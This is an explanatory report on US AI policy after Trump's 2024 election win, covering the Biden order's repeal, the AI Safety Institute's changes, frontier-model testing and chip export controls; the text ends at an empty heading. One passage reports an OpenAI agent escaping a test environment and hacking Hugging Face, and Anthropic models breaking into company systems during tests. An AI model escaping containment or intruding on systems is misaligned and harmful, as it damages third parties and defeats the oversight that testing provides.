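# Trump's election win of November 2024 and what it meant for AI policy

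## The election result and US AI policy on the day of the vote

Donald Trump won the United States presidential election of 5 November 2024, beating Vice President Kamala Harris by 312 electoral votes to 226. During the campaign he promised to cancel the main federal policy on artificial intelligence, an executive order that President Joe Biden had signed in 2023. The result therefore mattered a good deal to people who work on AI safety, which aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Within days they were publishing guesses about which of Biden's policies would survive.

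Trump won the popular vote narrowly, with 49.8 per cent to Harris's 48.3, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2024 Election by the Numbers* (2024). About 230,000 more votes for Harris, in the right mix across Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, would have made her president. Republicans also gained four seats in the Senate, which gave them 53 of the 100. The Associated Press, in *Republicans win 218 US House seats* (2024), did not report a Republican majority in the House of Representatives until 13 November, and the final tally was 220 seats to 215. The first commentary on AI policy therefore assumed a Republican House before the result was known.

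### Federal AI policy in November 2024

Congress had passed no general law on how companies may build or sell AI. The federal government instead had presidential instructions and agency rules.

The most important US AI policy on the day of the vote was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI ("the Biden order"). It required developers to share details of potentially risky models with the government and set new rules for federal agencies' own use of AI (Route Fifty, *Trump axes Biden's AI executive order*, 2025). An executive order is a president's direction to the executive branch, and the next president can withdraw it with a signature.

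The AI Safety Institute tested frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability of their time. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a technical agency within the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the national security memorandum, issued only weeks before election day, Biden told defence and intelligence agencies how to use and protect AI. The export controls require companies to get a government licence to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to certain buyers abroad.

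State legislatures had been much busier than Congress. They introduced 693 AI-related bills in 2024, up from 191 the year before, and enacted 113 of them, according to Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy. The bill that safety advocates cared about most was SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of frontier models, which the governor vetoed in September 2024.

### What Trump had said about AI

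Trump had said little about his plans for AI before the vote, as Axios' *Young AI just got a ticket to run wild* pointed out the day after. His clearest commitment dated from December 2023, when he told a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that he would "cancel Biden's artificial intelligence executive order" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans "on day one". According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he was accusing Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, of using AI to censor political speech. The article does not mention him raising the testing of dangerous models.

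The Republican Party (2024) then included the promise in its platform, which had two sentences on AI in a chapter on the economy. In the first, the party pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous Executive Order", which it said "hinders AI Innovation" and imposes "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. In the second, it proposed "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" as a replacement.

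The party did not say which ideas it considered leftwing. It plausibly meant the order's civil rights work, which by July 2024 had led to a rule applying non-discrimination requirements to AI in health programmes, as Defense One (2024) reported, and to guidance on agencies' use of AI in areas such as government benefits. The meaning of "human flourishing" was also unclear. The Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) noted that Trump had not explained the phrase in his long convention speech, and suggested the Vatican and the Chicago School of economics as possible sources. In November, anyone trying to work out what would replace the Biden order had only these few words and some press reports of drafts by Trump's allies.

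Trump's fullest remarks on AI came in an interview with Logan Paul, a YouTuber and professional wrestler, released on 13 June 2024. He called the technology "a superpower" and said that the United States had to lead China in it, which he thought depended largely on generating enough electricity. He also used the word "alarming", which commentators often quoted after the election. According to the Washington Examiner's *Social media influencer Logan Paul interviews former President Donald Trump*, he was referring specifically to a fake video of himself advertising a product, which scared him because he could not tell it from a real one. He then described a worse case, reported in TIME's *Trump Worries AI Deepfakes Could Trigger Nuclear War* (2024), in which a fake video shows an American president announcing a missile launch and a rival leader strikes back before finding out that the video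 is fake.

Accounts differ on what Trump meant by "super duper", another phrase from the interview. Transformer took "super duper AI" to be his name for superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Bedigan (2024), in *‘You’re fired!’*, reports that he was describing a program that rewrote one of his speeches in 15 seconds. The difference matters less because Trump raised loss of control elsewhere in the conversation. He told Paul that some people say AI "takes over the human race", and responded, "let's see how it all works out". He had evidently heard the argument but took no position on it, so it is hard to predict his policy from the remark in either direction.

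### Mowshowitz's newsletter and issue 89

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog and newsletter with about five posts a week, including a very long roundup of the week's AI news. The roundup usually starts with everyday uses of language models and covers catastrophic risk later. Mowshowitz mostly avoids heavily political subjects because he thinks they bring "more heat than light", and he warns readers that writing at this speed produces errors. In 2026 *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with him as guest, introduced his work as the closest thing the field has to "a running chronicle". His writing from the week of the election is useful here because it records what he expected before anyone could know what would happen.

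"AI #89: Trump Card" opens by saying that a lot had happened in AI that week but that "most people's focus was very much elsewhere". Mowshowitz congratulates Trump and then turns to the consequences for AI policy, all in well under a thousand words. The issue has more than twenty sections, and the others cover topics such as OpenAI's new search product, students who hand in AI-written theses, the AI company Anthropic's call for regulation, and OpenAI's talks with California about becoming a for-profit company.

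Mowshowitz expected Trump to revoke the Biden order and presumably the national security memorandum as well, and he did not know what, if anything, would replace them. He thought Trump would favour more energy generation and American competitiveness, but would lack attention for the subject and a government with the technical skill to act on it. He wrote that he would be "floored" if Trump understood superhuman AI beyond the level of a Hollywood film.

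Zvi Mowshowitz had been warmer toward Trump in the summer. In issue 69 of his newsletter, he responded to the Logan Paul interview by praising how naturally Trump treated an AI takeover as a reasonable worry. He also noted with some relief that Trump had not mentioned "wokeness" or bias, and concluded, "I can work with it". The Republican platform, with its line about leftwing ideas, came out the following month.

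Mowshowitz rejected the argument that little can be learned from a single election that forecasters had treated as roughly a coin flip. He argued that an election also produces a margin and many detailed results, which can count for or against a theory of how people vote. He put the polling error at only about 2 points and the outcome at around the 80th percentile of possible results for Trump, the 85th at most. He therefore advised "a substantial adjustment, but not a huge one". An error of 2 points is still larger than Trump's final lead of 1.5, so the polls could not have settled who would be setting AI policy in January, and people in the field had every reason to plan for a Trump victory.

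Chinese military researchers had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT from an early version of Meta's Llama, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #44* concluded from this that developers should stop releasing weights once models gain abilities of military relevance. Mowshowitz thought the incident hardly mattered, since the researchers had other models that would have worked fine, though he added that this could change as models improve.

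The week's other safety news was unrelated to the election. Google Project Zero (2024), the company's security research team, announced that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The researchers had shown the agent recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release. The team then failed to rediscover it with 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing (automated testing with huge numbers of varied inputs), but still thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as the agent. In July 2025, The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the agent had found a second SQLite flaw before attackers could use it. In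 *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues set out their case that the race to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is heading for catastrophe. Mowshowitz called their outlook bleak and was glad they had written it down. In "Taking AI Welfare Seriously", the philosophers Jeff Sebo, Robert Long, David Chalmers and others argued that some AI systems may plausibly soon deserve moral consideration. Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* revealed that Kyle Fish had joined Anthropic in mid-September to work on the question, and by April 2025 he was leading a research programme on it.

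### Changes in Congress

Republicans also won the Senate, which meant that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, would lose control of its agenda. Schumer had led a bipartisan group of senators that published an "AI roadmap" in May 2024, proposing guardrails and billions of dollars of investment. It was the closest thing Congress had to a general plan for AI. By 8 November, Transformer had cited a Politico report that the framework was "likely dead".

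Ted Cruz of Texas, who had been very critical of AI regulation, was due to take over the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles legislation on NIST and therefore on the AI Safety Institute. John Thune of South Dakota, then one of the favourites for majority leader, offered more hope to people who wanted some kind of AI law, since he had his own bipartisan AI bill. Republican senators elected him leader on 13 November, as WHYY's *Republicans win 218 U.S. House seats* (2024) reported.

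Neither Cruz nor Thune would be able to pass much on party votes alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and the Republicans had 53. Their House majority was thin and several members were about to leave for jobs in the administration, so the Council on Foreign Relations expected that for some months a single defector would be enough to block a bill. A federal AI statute, whether strict or permissive, would need Democratic support, but Trump could cancel the Biden order on his own.

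## Repealing the executive order, and the future of the AI Safety Institute

### What the Biden order required

Most of the Biden order assigned federal agencies tasks, many with deadlines. Only a small part applied to AI companies, and it relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. Biden told the Commerce Department to use the law to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model", a very capable general-purpose model that could threaten national security. The company had to describe its training plans, the steps it took to stop anyone stealing the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model.

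The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model. A developer could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day without violating the order. Officials would have the warning, but they would need authority under another law to act on it.

Biden set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, where an operation is one simple calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Suppose that each chip does 4×10^14 useful operations a second during training, roughly 40 per cent of what a leading chip of 2024 could do on paper. A company with 20,000 of these chips gets 8×10^18 operations a second. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days of continuous training. With 100,000 chips the same run takes 29 days. Very few companies could afford either, so the duty left start-ups and university labs alone. (For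 models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower.)

Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second. The 20,000 chips in the example reach about a fifth of that, so their owner would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

A threshold of this kind is easy to apply because a company can work out before training whether a model will exceed it. But it measures only the computation used to train a model. As training methods improve, developers can build an equally dangerous model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold.

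The order also required NIST to write guidance on the risks of generative AI, on secure software development and on how to run red-team tests. It required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, which OMB did in two memoranda.

### What revoking an order does

An executive order stops binding agencies the day a president revokes it, and they can drop any unfinished tasks. After repeal, the Commerce Department would no longer have to collect reports on large models, and companies would not have to submit them. The Defense Production Act would remain in force, so Trump or a later president could restore the requirement. In September 2024 the department had proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but on election day there was still no final regulation that would remain in effect after repeal.

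Work already finished under the executive order would survive its repeal. Agencies would keep the reports they have received, and companies could still follow NIST's guidance. Formal regulations, such as the health department's rule on discrimination, would stay in force until the agency withdrew them, which normally requires public notice and a comment period. OMB would have to rewrite its own memoranda. Trump would also have to cancel the national security memorandum separately, because Biden issued it as a separate document.

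Axios (2024) concluded the day after the vote that any repeal would be "largely moot", since the order was a year old and agencies were well into carrying it out. It added that Trump could still remove the reporting requirements for developers of dual-use foundation models. That exception deserves more weight than Axios gave it. The argument works for tasks that an agency does once, such as writing guidance, but not for reports, because every new model needs a new one. If the government stopped collecting them in January 2025, it would have information about the models of 2024 but would depend on companies to volunteer information about later ones. The reports were also the main thing the order required companies to do.

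Trump's allies already had possible replacements for Biden's executive order. Transformer cited a Washington Post report on one draft, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. It would have started "Manhattan Projects" for military AI, ordered a review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and created "industry-led" agencies to evaluate models and keep them secure. So even this draft provided for testing advanced models. The agencies would probably have good access to the models, since the companies own them, but they would be judging the same companies that ran the agencies. Jacob Helberg, an adviser to the data company Palantir, had reportedly prepared another order to dismantle Biden's rules, although he had expressed concern about terrorists using AI and about biological warfare.

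### Why the institute's fate was a separate question

Several outlets said that repealing the order could close the AI Safety Institute. Transformer wrote on 6 November that much of US AI governance, including the institute, was "currently based on the executive order". It corrected this two days later, after readers pointed out that the order doesn't mention the institute. Biden had told NIST to work on safety standards and evaluations, and the institute was doing that work. Repeal would therefore take away some of the institute's assignments but not abolish it.

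The Commerce Department set up the institute by administrative decision, announcing it in November 2023 and placing it inside NIST. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress had already told NIST to work on AI standards. Repealing the executive order would leave both the institute and NIST's mandate in place. But no law required the institute to exist, so a new commerce secretary could rename it, change its work or shut it down without asking Congress.

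The AI Safety Institute's access to models didn't depend on the executive order. In August 2024 NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every company building frontier models.

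The institute's supporters knew its position was weak. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a letter asking Congress to make it permanent by the end of the year. Transformer wrote that Trump's win made this more urgent. Congress ended its session without making the institute permanent.

Forecasts for the institute's work differed. Axios expected talk of safety and risk to give way to deregulation and competition with China. Transformer thought that a new order could give NIST and the institute many of the same tasks, though probably in a different mix. Samuel Hammond, who had taken part in the AI policy committee of Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump term, was more hopeful, saying that Trump's "supposed shadow transition" took AGI and its risks seriously.

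Much of the disagreement was about people. Transformer attributed much of what Biden had done on AI safety to a few motivated officials, such as Ben Buchanan and Bruce Reed, who were about to leave. Elon Musk was close to Trump and wanted a regulator with at least some "insight into what these companies are doing", which is close to what the reporting duty provided. Trump's first term also offered some reassurance, since he had signed two AI orders that The Atlantic considered similar to Biden's, but it was a poor guide to 2025 because AI had since become a partisan subject.

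### What Trump did in 2025

Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with many of Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is under two pages long. Its stated policy is to keep and extend American "dominance" in AI for the sake of national security, the economy and "human flourishing". The last phrase comes from the Republican Party platform, and neither document defines it.

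In the new order, Trump told three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify any actions that might hinder the new policy. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". Where that took time, they were to grant any exemptions the existing rules allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda. The review was necessary because revoking the Biden order did not by itself undo the agencies' earlier work. Trump did not replace the companies' duty to report, so the one lasting obligation that Axios had singled out ended.

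The advisers also had 180 days to write an action plan, which the administration published in July 2025. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the government's website for the plan, lists innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security as its three pillars. The plan supported model testing more than the campaign had suggested it would. It kept the security part of Biden's approach, calling on the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and giving much of this work to the former AI Safety Institute. It also told NIST to remove from its AI risk guidance the parts of Biden's approach that Republicans considered leftwing, namely references to misinformation and to diversity, equity and inclusion.

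In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with censorship and regulation. CAISI was to be industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing, look for security risks in American and foreign models, and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That September, it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and reported that they trailed American models in performance and security. Testing continued in 2025 under different priorities, as some people had predicted.

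On 11 December 2025 Trump also signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge in court state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so those laws stayed in force unless a court blocked them or Congress overrode them.

### The national security memorandum

Mowshowitz had expected Trump to cancel Biden's national security memorandum along with the executive order. The memorandum lasted until 5 June 2026, more than sixteen months into the new term, when Trump replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). According to a White House *Fact Sheet* (2026), Biden's memorandum was outdated and had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates".

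In the new memorandum, Trump tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to buy from several suppliers. They must also ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can switch off or substantially change a system the military depends on without the government's approval. The memorandum's safety provisions require AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and define controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The agencies had 120 days to submit standard methods for testing.

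In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC objects that Biden had emphasised human rights, civil liberties and privacy, while Trump's memorandum gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. This is a fair criticism of the text, which mostly states these protections as principles. Trump left the details to a classified annex and to a governance policy that officials had 90 days to write, so outsiders can check only part of the result.

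Biden's memorandum had made CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, the government's main point of contact for companies that wanted their models tested. Trump's memorandum gives no task to the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, and is not addressed to the commerce secretary.

### CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The centre still had no permanent leader in November. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

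On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order presented it as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Control of the centre was moving to the White House at the same time. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre about six months earlier: Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios had reportedly handled tech policy for Trump's transition team in November 2024. In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior staff report to the two officials.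 A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or withhold findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Associated Press called the budget "tiny" and reported that staff had left. The fear about independence is hard to test while the centre publishes nothing, and that is a good reason to take it seriously. If the centre released its results, outsiders could at least compare them with what the companies say.

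The centre is still legally a unit of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish the centre in statute and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. That is roughly what the letter of October 2024 had asked for, but both chambers would still have to pass the bill.

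### Federal oversight of frontier models in late 2026

Trump returned to the testing of frontier models on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), because he was concerned about hacking. The order directs officials to build classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

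All of this is voluntary. The section on frontier models says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing or mandatory approval before release. Biden's order required neither, but it did require companies to report.

The two presidents also set different thresholds. Biden's was public, so a company could tell in advance whether it applied. Trump's is secret, but it directly measures a dangerous ability, which is skill at hacking. Trump's order could therefore cover a highly skilled hacking model whose training was too modest to meet Biden's threshold, but it could miss a model that is good at helping people make biological weapons and poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety to AI security, and notes that the new arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

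The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's double role in helping to set the standard and then deciding which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the evaluations, because these centres don't depend on AI developers for money. This would take more time and money, but it would give someone outside the agency a chance to catch mistakes while keeping the tests classified.

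The subject became more urgent in late July, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic then said that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Days later, the administration finished the details of its voluntary tests, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). As of 10 September, the White House had still not released the framework (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

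Later that month Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with leading AI companies and asked them for "tremendous self-policing". At the announcement, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were following the accord, according to ABC News.

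In late 2026, there was no general federal duty to report a frontier model or have it tested. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. This went much further than the Biden order, which only required companies to submit information. Companies may therefore reasonably wonder what happens to a developer that declines a voluntary arrangement.

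Some members of Congress wanted fixed rules instead. On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with a Democratic cosponsor, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. The bill would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and assess catastrophic risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

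## Chip export controls and competition with China

Biden regulated AI hardware much more strictly than AI models. From October 2022, companies needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and they could rarely get one. The rules were meant to slow China's military, and Trump had restricted the Chinese company Huawei in his first term, so few people in November 2024 expected him to scrap them along with Biden's executive order on AI.

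### How the controls worked

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, issued the first rules on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it reached limits on both its processing power and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. BIS scores processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do per second by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on, and the limit was 4,800. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. It exchanges data at 900 gigabytes a second, against a limit of 600.

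Nvidia soon got around these limits by cutting the H100's data exchange to 400 gigabytes a second, leaving its processing power unchanged, and selling the result in China as the H800. BIS responded in October 2023 by dropping the data limit, so that a score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip. It also set lower limits for chips with a lot of processing power for their area.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a BIS score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is about half the main limit and just below 2,400, where some of the lower limits began. The H20's score is about 15 per cent of the H100's. But the score leaves out memory speed, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. A chip running a trained model spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, so the H20 was poor for training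 models but rather good for running them.

BIS also restricted chip-making machines, because China would not need to buy H100s if it could make comparable chips itself. Suppliers needed a licence to send American equipment to Chinese factories making advanced memory chips, or processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation and finer. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.) The United States also needed help from allies, because some of the most important machines are made elsewhere. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The Netherlands and Japan adopted their own restrictions in 2023.

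Chinese companies could still get restricted chips. Smugglers bought them through firms in third countries and sent them on with false paperwork. Renting was easier and often legal. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad. This was not an export to China because the chip never entered the country.

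### What people expected in November 2024

In "AI #89", Mowshowitz called Trump "very much a 'beat China' guy" but did not say what that would mean for chip sales. On 6 November Hamid Ekbia, who directs a policy institute at Syracuse University, predicted tighter controls on China, including on technologies needed to develop AI, according to Maxwell School's *Ekbia Speaks With TechCrunch About Trump’s Victory* (2024). In December, Carnegie Endowment's *What’s Next for U.S. AI Policy?* (2024) predicted that the controls would "gain momentum". Friedland, who writes the newsletter of a security think tank at Georgetown University, thought Trump was unlikely to roll back the October 2022 restrictions, partly because he had picked "China hawks" such as Marco Rubio and Michael Waltz for senior posts.

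The newsletter reports an argument by Miles Brundage, who had just left OpenAI, that too little regulation was much more likely to hold America back than too much. Mowshowitz read it as a case for narrow rules on security, export controls and open-weight models, not for regulation in general. An American company's lead is worth less if a Chinese group can steal its model's weights, download them or buy the chips to train its own model, however lightly the government regulates the company. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* later concluded that safety rules have so small an effect on the race that "even the sign is uncertain".

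Mowshowitz also wanted Trump to keep the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States. He was responding to the economist Alex Tabarrok, whose best case for AI under Trump was that he would keep the act and approve nuclear power plants. Mowshowitz supported both but called this "a shallow best case". The act was in some doubt because Trump had criticised it on Joe Rogan's podcast in October. According to Friedland, most observers did not expect a repeal, but Biden's officials were hurrying to finalise the rest of its $39 billion in incentives, including $6.6 billion for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's factories in Arizona. In March 2025 Trump asked Congress to scrap the act. That August his administration instead used grants promised to Intel to buy the government a stake of about 10 per cent in the company.

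Tariffs were another worry because many AI chips come from abroad. Goldman (2024) warned in *Think Donald Trump’s AI policy plans are predictable?* that Trump's planned tariffs could raise the cost of AI hardware and put American firms at a disadvantage. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers and chips from his broadest new tariffs. In January 2026 he put a 25 per cent tariff on a few advanced chips but exempted those bound for American data centres.

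A war over Taiwan would do far more damage to the chip supply than any tariff, because TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips there. Mowshowitz wrote that the forecasting site Metaculus now showed a "substantially greater risk" of a fight over the island. He gave no figures, but he probably meant a question on which users put the chance of a Chinese invasion by 2030 at 26 per cent if Trump won and 20 per cent if he lost. Only 44 people had answered it, so the six-point gap is weak support for "substantially". Hundreds of people have answered a broader Metaculus question, casens's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022). By late 2025 they put the chance of an invasion by 2028 at 10 per cent, half of what the site had shown earlier that year.

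### The Llama and Huawei cases

Two events that month showed how much could get past the controls. One was the news about ChatBIT, a Chinese military tool that developers at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science had built on Meta's Llama. According to the Center for AI Safety, they used a fairly small version of Llama, with 13 billion parameters, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They reported that it had about 90 per cent of the ability of OpenAI's GPT-4 but did not explain how they measured this.

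Meta replied that the use was "unauthorized" and broke its acceptable use policy, which forbids military applications. Three days later it opened its models to the US military. Mowshowitz laughed at the reply, since Meta has no way to enforce a policy on people who have already downloaded the weights. He was right that the episode mattered little, because a small, dated model and an unexplained score are not much of a military gain. But it did expose a gap in the export controls, since the United States was restricting the chips China could use to train models while an American company gave away models it had already trained.

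The second case was more serious for the controls. The Commerce Department ordered TSMC to halt shipments of some advanced chips to Chinese customers after a chip made by TSMC turned up in Huawei's most advanced AI processor. Huawei had been under US restrictions since 2019 and could not legally order such a chip, so another company had probably ordered it on Huawei's behalf. A chip factory receives a design and a customer's name, which may not reveal who will end up with the product. In January 2025 BIS therefore told factories to presume that certain advanced chips were restricted AI chips unless a trusted designer or packaging company showed otherwise.

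### Biden's last rule and the H20

That same month, in Biden's final days, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip licensing to most of the world. About 18 close allies could buy chips almost without restriction. Countries under US arms embargoes, including China, remained largely unable to buy them. Most others got a national allowance equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s through 2027, although trusted data centre companies could apply for more. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted open-weight models, so it would not have restricted the model on which ChatBIT was built.

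Chip companies and several US partners objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period in which exporters could not be sure which parts still applied.

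Trump's first move on China fit the forecasts. In April 2025 his administration halted sales of the H20 to China, going further than Biden had. Within three months it reversed itself and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. The reversal came in the same month as the AI Action Plan, which called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China.

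### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Both chips score 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and almost seven times the H20's score.

BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026 and began considering each such application on its merits, where before it had in effect presumed refusal. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), sellers had to show that the exports would not leave American customers short and that the Chinese buyers screened their own users. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips.

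The administration's main argument for selling was commercial. Lutnick had said of the H20 that Chinese developers should stay dependent on American technology. On this reasoning, developers who could not buy from Nvidia would buy from Huawei, giving it the money and customers to catch up. Officials also pointed out that Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that controls should "evolve with changes in technology".

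Critics replied that China was short of exactly this kind of computing power and that Huawei could not yet supply enough of it. Their best evidence came from DeepSeek, whose R1 model impressed the industry in January 2025 and led some commentators to conclude that the controls had failed. Brundage disagreed in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology. He said that DeepSeek had become efficient because it lacked chips, and that the company itself had named US export controls as its main bottleneck. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* instead cites R1 and a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, as signs that restricting China "has shown its limits". Brundage's argument is more convincing. A strong Chinese model proves that the controls did not stop Chinese AI, but their effect should be judged against what the same engineers would have built with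 all the chips they wanted.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the normally confidential licence records for AI chip sales to China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 75,000 from Nvidia alone. By comparison, Biden's rule would have given a friendly country outside the inner circle a basic allowance of about 50,000 H100s. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the four Chinese buyers the committee singled out are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. The Information's *U.S. Commerce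 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

But the records, which date from May, mark the sales "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because the Chinese government had its own import licences and wanted companies to buy Chinese chips. The first deliveries under the Chinese licences went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged that they came too late for Nvidia because domestic chips had taken over the market. Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China.

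The outcome so far complicates both sides' arguments. Critics feared that China would receive large numbers of chips, but public evidence suggests that it has not. The administration wanted to keep China dependent on American hardware, and the Chinese government appears to have recognized that aim.

### The rule of November 2026

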